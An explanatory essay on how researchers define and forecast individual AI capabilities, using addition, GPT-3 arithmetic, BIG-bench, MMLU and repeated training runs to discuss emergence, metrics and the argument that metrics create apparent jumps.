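# What counts as a single capability when predicting which abilities AI models will gain

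## What a prediction about a capability has to specify

Researchers try to predict what a new artificial intelligence model will be able to do before a company trains it. One practical reason, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is that if models suddenly became able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities at some size, that would be harder to handle than an improvement people saw coming. Every such forecast has a unit of prediction, which is the thing whose appearance or level researchers are trying to predict. Choosing that unit is difficult even for an ability as simple as adding two numbers.

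A language model is a program that receives text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or numbers. Given "23 + 34 =", a model that adds well puts most of the probability on the token "57". The model computes these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the model predicts a large body of text better. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts text. For each token, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss is the average penalty. If "57" comes next, the penalty is 0.69 when the model gave it a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 when the model gave it 0.01.

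Loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training. Researchers fit a formula called a scaling law to this decline and use it to estimate the loss of a model before it is trained. The formula doesn't predict whether the model will be able to do a specific task such as addition, and CSET notes that performance on individual tasks changes far less smoothly than loss does.

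During a training run, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, so that they can test the partly trained model later. A random seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, including the starting weights. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as choosing all the starting weights again at random.

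### Four descriptions of addition

The question "When will models be able to add?" has a different answer for each of the usual ways of describing the ability. The most familiar way is a benchmark score. A benchmark consists of a set of test questions, called items, and a metric, which is the rule for turning a model's outputs into a score. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and counted correct answers. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. They judged all three competent. By that standard, models could add by 2021, the year GPT-J was released. If a forecaster had required a score of 90%, the first of these three to qualify would be Llama3.1-8B, released in 2024.

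Addition is also a procedure that a model learns. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents a number a as a point on a kind of helix. One coordinate grows linearly with a, and the others are pairs, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair behaves like a clock hand that goes round once every T numbers. To add 34 to 23, the hand on the dial with a hundred marks moves 34 marks from 23 to 57, while the hand on the dial with ten marks moves 4 marks from 3 to 7, which gives the last digit. Researchers call this the "Clock" algorithm. To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum, replaced its internal state for the first number with the state their formula gives for another number, and measured how much this raised the raw score of the answer to the altered sum. At the best layer, the score rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34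 when they inserted the model's own state for the other number.

That is good evidence for the helix but weaker evidence for the whole algorithm, because they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into a third. They also don't claim that every model adds this way. Gemma-2-9B reads each digit as a separate token and must do extra work to put the digits together. Other researchers describe messier arrangements. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) traces separate machinery for separate digit positions, and *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) finds components in Llama-3.1-8B that fetch the numbers using a collection of unrelated rules of thumb. A forecast that models will learn the Clock algorithm could therefore be wrong about a model that gets every sum right.

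A prediction can also define a capability by components of the model, such as attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. In tests by Kantamneni and Tegmark, just 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads accounted for 83.9% of the heads' total contribution to addition. Eleven mainly bring the two numbers to the last position, five write out the answer, and four do some of both. If the capability is defined as these heads, predicting when it will appear means predicting the training step at which they take up their roles, and the answer applies to one training run of one model. It would not establish whether the model adds correctly, because most of the arithmetic happens in the multilayer perceptrons, layers that transform the information at a single position.

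Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, place a task like addition on a scale of quantitative reasoning. They wrote 18 rubrics that grade what an item demands, from 0 for no demand up to 5 and beyond, and they estimate each model's ability on the same scales. A model with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail an item with demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the model's level there is only 2. On this approach, addition has no single date at which a model gains it, because the model should become able to do a given sum when its level passes what that sum demands.

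A model's score can also change when the exercise's level on the scale does not. Suppose an examiner puts ten simple additions into one exercise and marks it correct only if all ten are correct. Zhou and colleagues observe that the exercise is much harder, though its demand for quantitative reasoning has not changed. If each model answers ten random sums separately, with the accuracies above, GPT-J would get all ten right about 11% of the time (0.805¹⁰) and Llama3.1-8B about 82% (0.980¹⁰).

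### What it is to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* argues, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". In their running example, two-digit addition, a model tries to add when adding is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has intentions.

Harding and Sharadin propose testing how a model's output responds to changes in the question. If the question is "What is 23 + 34?", changing 23 to 24 should change the output, but rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. If a user tells the model to output 57 whatever comes next and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer is correct. But the model would presumably also give 57 for 24 + 34, so the success is a coincidence and not evidence of addition. An evaluator using this test discards such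 outputs and measures how reliably the model succeeds on the rest.

The full definition requires reliable success under at least one set of background conditions, meaning the wording of the prompt, the method of picking an output and other features of the test setting. So on a graph of scores against model size, the ability arrived no later than the smallest model that passes, provided that model's successes were genuine attempts. A smaller model may also have had the ability but failed because of a poor prompt.

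The account sets no figure for "reliably" and lets the threshold depend on the capability; for a harmful one, a single success may be cause for concern. The test uses only behaviour, so it cannot separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs. For those cases, the account recommends looking inside the model. It also discusses a model trained so thoroughly that it never attempts hate speech under any prompt. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, but "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of it. For addition, a rule of thumb that gives the right answer on every item counts as a way of being able to do the task, so a model need not use the Clock algorithm, or any tidy algorithm.

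### Three meanings of emergence

Much of the argument about sudden capabilities turns on the word "emergence". In 2022 Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger models have, and they concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models; Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, quote the passage. Wei and colleagues also excluded abilities that arrive gradually, although, as CSET points out, the short form of their definition does not mention suddenness. The word thus came to cover three separate claims:

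- The ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.
- The rise is sharp, meaning that a small increase in scale takes the score from near its floor to near its ceiling.
- The rise is unpredictable from the results of smaller models.

None of these implies another. CSET gives the example of professional basketball players, who gained skills they lacked at the age of five through years of small improvements. A new ability can therefore appear without a sharp change. In the ten-sum exercise, the score rises sharply even though the model could already add. GPT-J gets four single sums in five right but scores near the floor on the exercise, and a moderate gain in single-sum accuracy raises the exercise score steeply. This steep rise is also predictable from the single-sum figures, by raising them to the tenth power.

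A model's score can be unpredictable even if it rises gradually across the whole range of model sizes, because developers may change the training data or someone may find a better prompt. An ability that no small model has may still be quite predictable if something else that can be measured in small models indicates when it will appear. Whether an ability is unpredictable therefore always depends on the measurements and the method that the forecaster had.

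Two other uses of "emergence" cause confusion. Some researchers apply the word to a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, count a capability as emerged if the finished model's most likely next token is correct, and they date it to the point in training when this first happens. This compares earlier and later states of one model, which can show a jump even where comparing finished models shows gradual improvement. In the science of complex systems, emergence means that a system can be described in a new, simpler way at a higher level, as when a liquid is described by its flow rather than by the paths of its molecules. Krakauer and colleagues stress that this requires no abrupt change. Emergence in this sense concerns how to describe a network, and by itself it doesn't give forecasters an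 event to date.

### Four choices that fix a prediction

A forecaster has to decide which behaviours to group together as one capability. The granularity of that grouping can range from one predicted token to a group of benchmarks. "Adding" could mean sums below 100 or sums of any length, and all three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested struggled with the larger numbers even within the range tested. It could also include checking someone else's sum, but *The Validation Gap* (2025) distinguishes the circuits that compute a result from those that detect an error in one, and finds models that can do arithmetic but fail to check it.

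Researchers disagree about how small a group of items can define a capability. Baherwani and colleagues build each of their main tasks on a single item, because the moment of emergence varies slightly between items and averaging would blur it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) instead defines a capability as a stable pattern over a group of similar items, because one failed item may reflect ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer. Both approaches are sensible for their purposes. A single item suits someone studying when a mechanism forms, but it is a poor basis for telling a customer that a model can add.

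The larger the group, the more a forecaster needs a reason to think that its members belong together. This is a matter of what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it names. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) sets out three accounts of it. On the first, an ability such as reasoning gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities, and researchers test it by looking for the expected correlations. On the second, evidence only has to support how people use the score. The third is the strictest and requires that the ability exists and plays a causal role.

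A prediction also has to specify how answers are scored. Exact match gives a point only for the right answer, but the probability a model assigns to the right answer can rise for a long time before that answer becomes its first choice. The prediction has to include the number of answer options too, because a model can gain points by guessing on multiple-choice questions.

A prediction also has to specify the test conditions, including the prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark first gave their models only the sum, and got much better results after adding instructions. The models' parameters hadn't changed, so a chart based on the first prompts would have shown addition appearing later. Telling a model to work step by step can also improve its mathematics considerably without further training. A forecast about a future model therefore has to specify whether such aids count, including ones not yet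 invented.

Finally, a prediction has to specify the horizontal axis. Parameter count is the traditional choice, but Pythia-6.9B has more parameters than GPT-J and is slightly worse at addition, while Llama3.1-8B is only a little larger than either and is far better. Training data or compute may be a more sensible way to order models. Training steps are suitable for studying a single run. Most readers want a calendar date, which is the hardest to forecast because it combines a scientific question (what can a model of a given scale do?) with an economic one (what scale will companies pay for, and when?). An error on either question can make the forecast wrong.

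### The candidate units

Most public discussion uses the benchmark task as the unit, such as three-digit addition, with one score for all its items. When the benchmark is broad, that score can mix subject knowledge with the ability to answer in the required format, and it also depends on the luck of a single training run. Theorists have proposed much smaller units called quanta, which are indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill that a network either has or has not learned. Others look for skills in a model's predictions by grouping tokens that the model seems to predict in the same way. Another possible unit is the circuit, a set of components inside the network that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as the heads and layers that perform addition in GPT-J.

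Experimenters can also define the skills themselves and train models on small tasks made for the purpose. Some forecasters group a benchmark's items by difficulty and extrapolate each group separately. Others infer a few latent abilities, unobserved quantities that account for scores on many benchmarks at once. A time horizon measures what a model can do by the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

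## Three-digit addition and BIG-bench: the benchmark task as the unit

The best-known early example of an emergent ability is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested these models on ten arithmetic tasks, each with a name and a fixed definition. "Three-digit addition" meant adding two whole numbers picked at random from 0 to 999. Each task had 2,000 problems, the prompt included some worked examples, and only exactly right answers counted as correct.

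The largest model got 80.2% of the three-digit sums right. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved only half of the two-digit addition and subtraction problems and scored below 10% on every other task. To check whether the largest model had memorised the answers, the researchers searched its training data for the 2,000 three-digit sums and found only 17. Many of its wrong answers came from mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was working through the calculation.

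### How abilities came to have a model size

Two years later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed examples like this one in a table, with the model size at which each ability emerges. The table gives 13 billion parameters for adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, and 175 billion for four- and five-digit numbers. GPT-3 gets only about 8% of three-digit sums right at 13 billion, but this counts as emergence because it is clearly above chance and the scores of smaller models are not. From the same scores, someone who needs a model that is usually right would say three-digit addition emerges at 175 billion, a size more than 13 times larger.

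Many of the other examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from contributors across the field. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of these tasks by hand and labelled 67 as emergent. In 25 cases the first model to beat chance was GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA, and in 42 it was PaLM, a later Google model with up to 540 billion parameters. Two of the researchers agreed on each label, because "near-random" has no fixed cut-off.

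Arithmetic tasks appeared in every group. Scores on "simple arithmetic" rose smoothly, "modified arithmetic" jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA, "elementary math qa" jumped with PaLM, and no model beat chance on "multistep arithmetic". Whether arithmetic ability appears suddenly therefore depends on which task is used to measure it.

The model size in the table isn't a fixed property of the task either. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters while larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 did not. Wei and colleagues suggest this may be because PaLM had better training data and split numbers into single digits. Much smaller models have since become able to add. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gets every problem right on a simple addition test, and OLMo 2 with 7 billion gets 99%.

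A flat curve can also mislead forecasters. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers thought the network's design or training objective might be the cause and suggested training a different kind of model. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they proposed.

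### Linearity and breakthroughness

BIG-bench has two measures of how a task's score changes with model size, called linearity and breakthroughness. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate the formulas. First, put the models in order of size and write down their scores. A step is the difference between one score and the next. The range, I, is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest does. Then:

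- linearity = I ÷ √(mean of the squared steps)
- breakthroughness = I ÷ √(median of the squared steps)

If five models score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, every step is 20, so both measures equal 80 ÷ 20 = 4. If they instead score 0, 0, 1, 8 and 80, the range is the same, but the steps are 0, 1, 7 and 72. The last step dominates the mean, so linearity falls to 2.2. It has little effect on the median, so breakthroughness rises to 16. Linearity is highest when a score climbs in equal steps, and both jumps and reversals lower it. Breakthroughness is high when the overall rise is large but most of the steps are small.

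Both formulas use model size only to put the scores in order. The step from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters counts the same as the step from 13 to 175 billion, though the first roughly doubles the model's size and the second increases it about thirteenfold. If OpenAI had trained a few models in between, the big jump in addition scores might have become several moderate ones, and breakthroughness would have fallen with no change to the largest model. Breakthroughness also has no finite value when scores stay the same across more than half the steps, which can easily happen if the small models all score zero.

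### What three-digit addition looks like digit by digit

The scores usually quoted for GPT-3's three largest sizes on three-digit addition are about 1%, 8% and 80%. A calculation illustrates how much of that jump could come from the scoring rule. If every answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently with the same probability p, the chance of an exactly right answer is p³, so p is the cube root of the score.

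| Parameters | Exact match | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | about 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | about 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | about 80% | 93% |

The score in the middle column rises eightyfold, while the implied accuracy per digit rises about fourfold. Accuracy per digit gains 21 points in the first doubling of size, then 50 points over the nearly four doublings between the last two sizes, or about 13 points per doubling. On this calculation, the improvement per doubling was already shrinking when the published score rose sharply.

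This is an illustration, not a measurement of GPT-3, because its assumptions are wrong in several ways. About half the sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 have four digits. If all of them did, the implied accuracies would be 32%, 53% and 95%. Carrying links the digits, so they aren't independent. GPT-3 also doesn't necessarily write one digit at a time. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) says that models with a fixed vocabulary split large numbers in unpredictable ways, and according to *Tokenization counts* (2024), a number of seven to nine digits takes three tokens in the later GPT-3.5.

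The calculation has a more serious problem with sums of other lengths. The largest GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit sums right, 25.5% of four-digit sums and somewhat under 10% of five-digit sums. If the answer to each sum is counted as having as many digits as the numbers being added, the implied accuracies per digit are 100%, 71% and about 62%, compared with 93% for three-digit sums. At 93% per digit, GPT-3 would have got about 74% of four-digit sums right. Having more digits to get right therefore explains only a small part of its drop in accuracy on longer sums.

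One possible reason is that a model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports tests of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, on adding numbers with up to nine digits. The researchers chose arithmetic because they expected a good model to learn general rules for it, but they found that Gemma-2-2b had not. If GPT-3 was similar, two-digit and four-digit addition were separate abilities, and a forecaster could not treat them as easy and hard versions of one ability.

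### The argument that the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, make a general argument out of this kind of calculation. They start with a model's loss per token and suppose that it falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, for example as

loss = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. Loss is −ln p, so the probability of getting a token right is p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1. If a task requires L tokens in a row to be right, accuracy is roughly p to the power L. When L is large, accuracy stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

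Their alternative metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to turn the model's answer into the right one. For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, this distance is roughly L × (1 − p), so it falls in proportion to the error per token. For the same model outputs, exact match shows a jump while edit distance shows steady improvement.

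The GPT-3 addition scores fit this model fairly well. Taking −ln of the exact-match score gives L times the loss, so one can fit the curve without knowing L. A curve through the two smaller models gives about 79% for the largest, which scored 80.2%. The close match is partly luck, because the curve would give 87% if the smallest model's "about 1%" was really 0.5%, or 71% if it was 1.5%. The fit was also made with hindsight, but it suggests that someone with accurate scores for the smaller models might have foreseen the jump.

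Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact match jumped at the largest model size, while edit distance improved gradually. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance. A short test can easily miss such rare successes, since a model with 22% accuracy per digit would get a five-digit answer right about once in 2,000 attempts. They also found that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer got longer, as p to the power L implies.

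These results support the argument, but they come from few models. OpenAI offered only four sizes for outsiders to query at the time (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters), with a 26-fold gap between the last two. The graphs can't rule out a sudden change within that gap under either metric.

Next, Schaeffer and colleagues examined the claims about BIG-bench. They reasoned that if emergence were a property of the model and the task, it should appear under any sensible metric. They computed a score with the same formula as breakthroughness and found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in Wei's hand-labelled list appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the right option gets the highest probability.

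That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench results use those two metrics overall. If most do, most emergent cases would fall under them anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared when they rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the right answer.

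They also raised a statistical concern. With about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, some combinations will show a jump by chance. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, though those figures multiply to 88,000.)

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the score rose sharply. Models that classify handwritten characters improved steadily on single characters, but their score jumped when the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a group right. These experiments show that a metric alone can create a jump. They can't show that this happened in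 language models, and the researchers claim only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages of this kind.

### Jumps that other metrics do not remove

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss improved among the smaller LaMDA models even while the task score stayed near chance, as Schaeffer and colleagues would later predict. But scores still jumped on three tasks in which the model writes out its answer, even under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference answer.

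Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these partial-credit metrics are sharp too. BLEU counts matching runs of one to four words and multiplies the results together, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four. In their simulations, a small change in the error rate per token sharply changed both BLEU and ROUGE. A jump in these scores therefore doesn't show whether the model's ability jumped too.

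Wei and colleagues also saw a bend in the loss itself on three of the six tasks, at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply. The mirage argument depends on loss falling smoothly, so it can't explain this bend. However, how sharp a bend looks depends partly on the choice of axes.

Exact scoring doesn't always produce a jump, either. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* also includes five tasks that require restoring a scrambled word. Scores on most of these rose fairly smoothly with model size, even though the model had to produce a whole word. No model could restore a reversed word.

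Smooth loss can also hide changes that most people would describe as learning something new. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The loss on the right answers fell smoothly with size. But the smallest models didn't seem to understand the question, larger ones mostly answered "George Washington" to both, and only the largest told the two presidents apart. A forecaster could predict the loss accurately and still not know at what size a model would stop confusing them.

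### Why multiple-choice scores remain hard to predict

A year after the mirage paper, the same three researchers and several others studied why forecasts of multiple-choice scores were still poor. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's output into a score.

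The first step takes the probability that the model gives to the right answer out of everything it could write. The second keeps only the options listed in the question and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The third gives a point if the right option has the highest probability.

Most of the difficulty in predicting the score comes from the second step. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and three wrong options 1% each. The right option's share is 2/5, or 40%, and the model gets the point. A larger model gives the right option 4%, one wrong option 6%, and the other two 1% each. The right option is now twice as likely and the loss on it has fallen, but its share is only 33% and the model loses the point. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options.

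Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute within a model family. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log of the right answer's probability. When they rescaled that probability over the listed options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only 40% of questions. Converting the results to accuracy weakened the relationship further.

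The Brier score did not help, because it also uses the rescaled probabilities. In the 2023 paper, switching to the Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps, and the researchers had recommended continuous metrics as probably better for forecasting. The 2024 results qualify that recommendation, because they show that a continuous metric can make a curve smoother without making it easier to predict. The 2024 results are for single questions, though, and averaging over many questions or benchmarks may give a steadier trend. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers may be able to find scaling laws for the wrong options too.

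### When only the right answer will do

Edit distance is useful for studying how a model improves, but few people who need a sum care about it. The sum of 4,812 and 3,975 is 8,787. If every digit is a token, the answers 8,777 and 1,787 have the same edit distance because each has one wrong digit, although one is off by 10 and the other by 7,000. A user who needs the total can't rely on either, so exact match is the right metric for that user, and a steep rise in it is a real change in what the model is useful for.

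In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a similar point about reasoning by comparing a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepts that a different metric can smooth many of these sharp curves. But he doesn't think that makes every emergent ability a mirage, because many real tasks, like the exercise of ten sums, require every step to be right.

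Barak adds that people often don't know how to break a task into simpler parts before someone has solved it. With addition, the digits are an obvious place to start, though even there the accuracy per digit changed with the length of the sum. With a mathematical proof or a large program, a forecaster may not know which steps to measure, or how many there will be. The p-to-the-power-L formula then helps little with a forecast, even if it could explain the result afterwards. For forecasting, I think this is the strongest reply to the mirage argument, since a smooth loss curve doesn't show which tasks the next model will solve.

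Zhao and colleagues responded more recently to the mirage argument. They trained many small models of the same size on addition, changing only the random seed. The runs still fell into separate groups of successes and failures when scored by a continuous measure of loss.

A smoother metric also leaves open which items belong to the task. One graph in Wei and colleagues combines three-digit addition, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication into a single arithmetic score. OpenAI's researchers had scored the three separately, and the largest GPT-3 got 80.2%, 94.2% and 29.2%. The average is 68%, which isn't close to any of the three. Replacing exact match with edit distance would change these numbers, but it would give no reason to group multiplication with addition or to exclude four-digit sums. The choice of items also affects the shape of the curve, since the score on a mix of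 easy and hard items can rise gradually even if the model learns each kind suddenly.

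## MMLU and repeated training runs: what belongs inside the unit

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam used to measure how much a language model knows. It covers 57 topics in the humanities, social science, STEM and other fields. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. Wei and colleagues listed MMLU as an emergent ability because scores for Gopher and Chinchilla, two families of DeepMind models, stayed near chance in small models and rose steeply in larger ones.

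To predict the next such rise, a forecaster has to decide what "doing well on MMLU" includes. It could mean only knowing the subjects, or also being able to answer in the required form. It could refer to one training run, or to all the runs a developer might have made with the same recipe.

### Knowledge and answer format

Suppose a test question is "What is the largest planet in the solar system?" and options A to D are Mars, Jupiter, Venus and Saturn. A model may give "Jupiter" a high probability after the words "The largest planet is" and still not reply "B". To be scored correct, it also has to connect the answer to its letter.

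A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Let k be the share of answers the model knows, and f the share of questions on which it handles the format correctly. When it handles the format but doesn't know the answer, it guesses. If the examiner gives nothing for a reply that isn't one of the four letters, then

score = f × (k + (1 − k)/4).

With k = 0.4, the score rises from 0 to 55% as f goes from 0 to 1, although the model has learned nothing new about any subject. Many examiners instead take as the answer whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability. A model with no grasp of the format then scores about 25%, so the score rises from about 25% to 55%.

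This could explain why Wei and colleagues found that the jump to the largest Gopher and Chinchilla models was biggest in social science and the humanities and smallest in STEM, though all the topics use the same format. If the models knew half the answers in the humanities and a fifth in STEM, mastering the format would raise their scores from 25% to about 63% in the humanities and 40% in STEM. But the same pattern would appear if the largest models had simply learned more about the humanities, so the breakdown by subject doesn't show which explanation is right.

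The idea of separating an ability from the demands of a test comes from research on children, who may fail a task because they misunderstand the question or can't hold all of it in memory. Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, and they call these side requirements task demands. For example, using larger numbers in a sum makes the arithmetic harder, while turning the sum into a word problem adds a task demand.

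Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on a more demanding and a less demanding version of each test. For grammar, the less demanding version checked whether the model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. The more demanding version showed the model both sentences and told it to reply 1 or 2. For number puzzles, the more demanding version required the model to write the answer, while the less demanding version compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of answers. They also tested the models on predicting the last word of a passage and on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer.

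Models generally did worse on the more demanding versions, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. Hu and Frank measured most of these gaps in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is accuracy, which avoids the problem that a gap in percentage points has to shrink as scores approach 100%. The link with model size was statistically significant for grammar, number puzzles and word prediction, but not for the trick questions. For Pythia models, however, the gap hardly changed with size in several tests. In a single training run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the ability also appeared earlier on the less demanding versions of the two tests Hu and Frank tried.

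Zhao and colleagues cite Hu and Frank when they attribute MMLU's sudden rises to the answer format, but Hu and Frank did not test MMLU, so their work supports that claim only by analogy. The closest analogy is their grammar test with numbered sentences, which, like MMLU, lists the options and asks for a label.

More recently, *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked individual facts through training and reported when a model became able to recall them in six question formats. Here emergence means a rise in performance during one training run. The model could complete a sentence with the right fact after 70,000 training steps, answer an open question after 85,000 and answer a multiple-choice question after 99,000. It could answer negated multiple-choice questions only after 868,000 steps, and judge whether a statement was true only at a still later stage of training.

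The same study suggests that the split between knowledge and format is too simple. If a model stored each fact once and learned the formats separately, a fact it could recall in one format should soon be available in every other format it had mastered. The researchers checked this for 1,031 combinations of a fact and a format. By the training step at which they expected the fact to be available, the model could recall it in 72% of multiple-choice cases but only 32% of sentence-completion cases. Part of what looks like knowledge of a subject may therefore be knowledge of how to answer one kind of question about it.

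### Hundreds of runs of the same small model

Training the same model twice with different random seeds produces two different models, and their benchmark scores may differ. Scaling graphs usually don't show this variation because they plot one run at each size. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the outcome depends on the seed by training small models, with 250 runs on counting and 200 on addition at each size.

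In the counting task, a model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write out the sequence between them. The models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, they trained on sums of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit sums. They wrote the digits in reverse order and had markers to show which digits lined up. Both tests measure whether a model has learned a procedure that works on longer problems than those it trained on.

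At many model sizes, the addition runs fell into a successful group and a failing group, with few in between. As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The average score and the share of runs that scored above 20% changed more gradually.

A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failing runs 5%, and that 40% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next. The average score rises from 39% to 56%, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 36% chance of seeing a jump from failure to success, a 48% chance of seeing both models succeed or both fail, and a 16% chance of seeing the larger model do far worse than the smaller one.

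On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that one seed gave a steep jump as model size increased and another gave a nearly straight line, though the data and training settings were the same. They point out that the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate random draws.

Some changes with model size were abrupt even across all runs. In the addition task, successful runs first appeared when the models had three layers, or when each layer had two attention heads. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at that size still failed, so the ability becomes possible at a smaller size than the one at which a typical run has it. In the counting task, one-layer models were almost perfect on the lengths they were trained on, but none succeeded on longer sequences.

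On the counting task, making the models wider lowered their average score over part of the range. The successful runs kept improving, but fewer runs succeeded. A forecaster who saw only the averages might have concluded that larger models were worse at counting.

Averages can also hide whether individual models have learned a rule. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. A model could learn the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, or a shortcut that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The test used sentences on which the shortcut fails. With three layers, most models scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average of 70% could therefore mean that hardly any model has learned the rule, or that seven in ten have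 learned it completely.

The average score also jumped in this task, from near 0 to 80%, when Zhao and colleagues raised the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule to 10%. Whether averaging over runs smooths out a jump depends on how quickly the chance of success changes.

### Eighty versions of Qwen2.5

Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so for MMLU Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper substitute. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output head, which produces the next-token probabilities. Then they trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, though they note in the appendix that limited computing power held them to 20 runs in some cases.

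The results for the smaller model depended heavily on the share of practice questions:

| Share of MMLU data | Result for Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs score near 0 |
| 10% | One group near 0, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All runs at about 25% or above |

A score near 0 is far below the 25% expected from guessing, and it means that the model doesn't produce valid answers at all. Runs in the higher group consistently reply in the right form, and those well above 25% have also recovered some of their knowledge. The two groups in the middle row therefore differ mostly in how well they handle the format, and much less in the knowledge that MMLU tests. In the earlier formula, f is close to 0 in one group and close to 1 in the other, while k is small in both.

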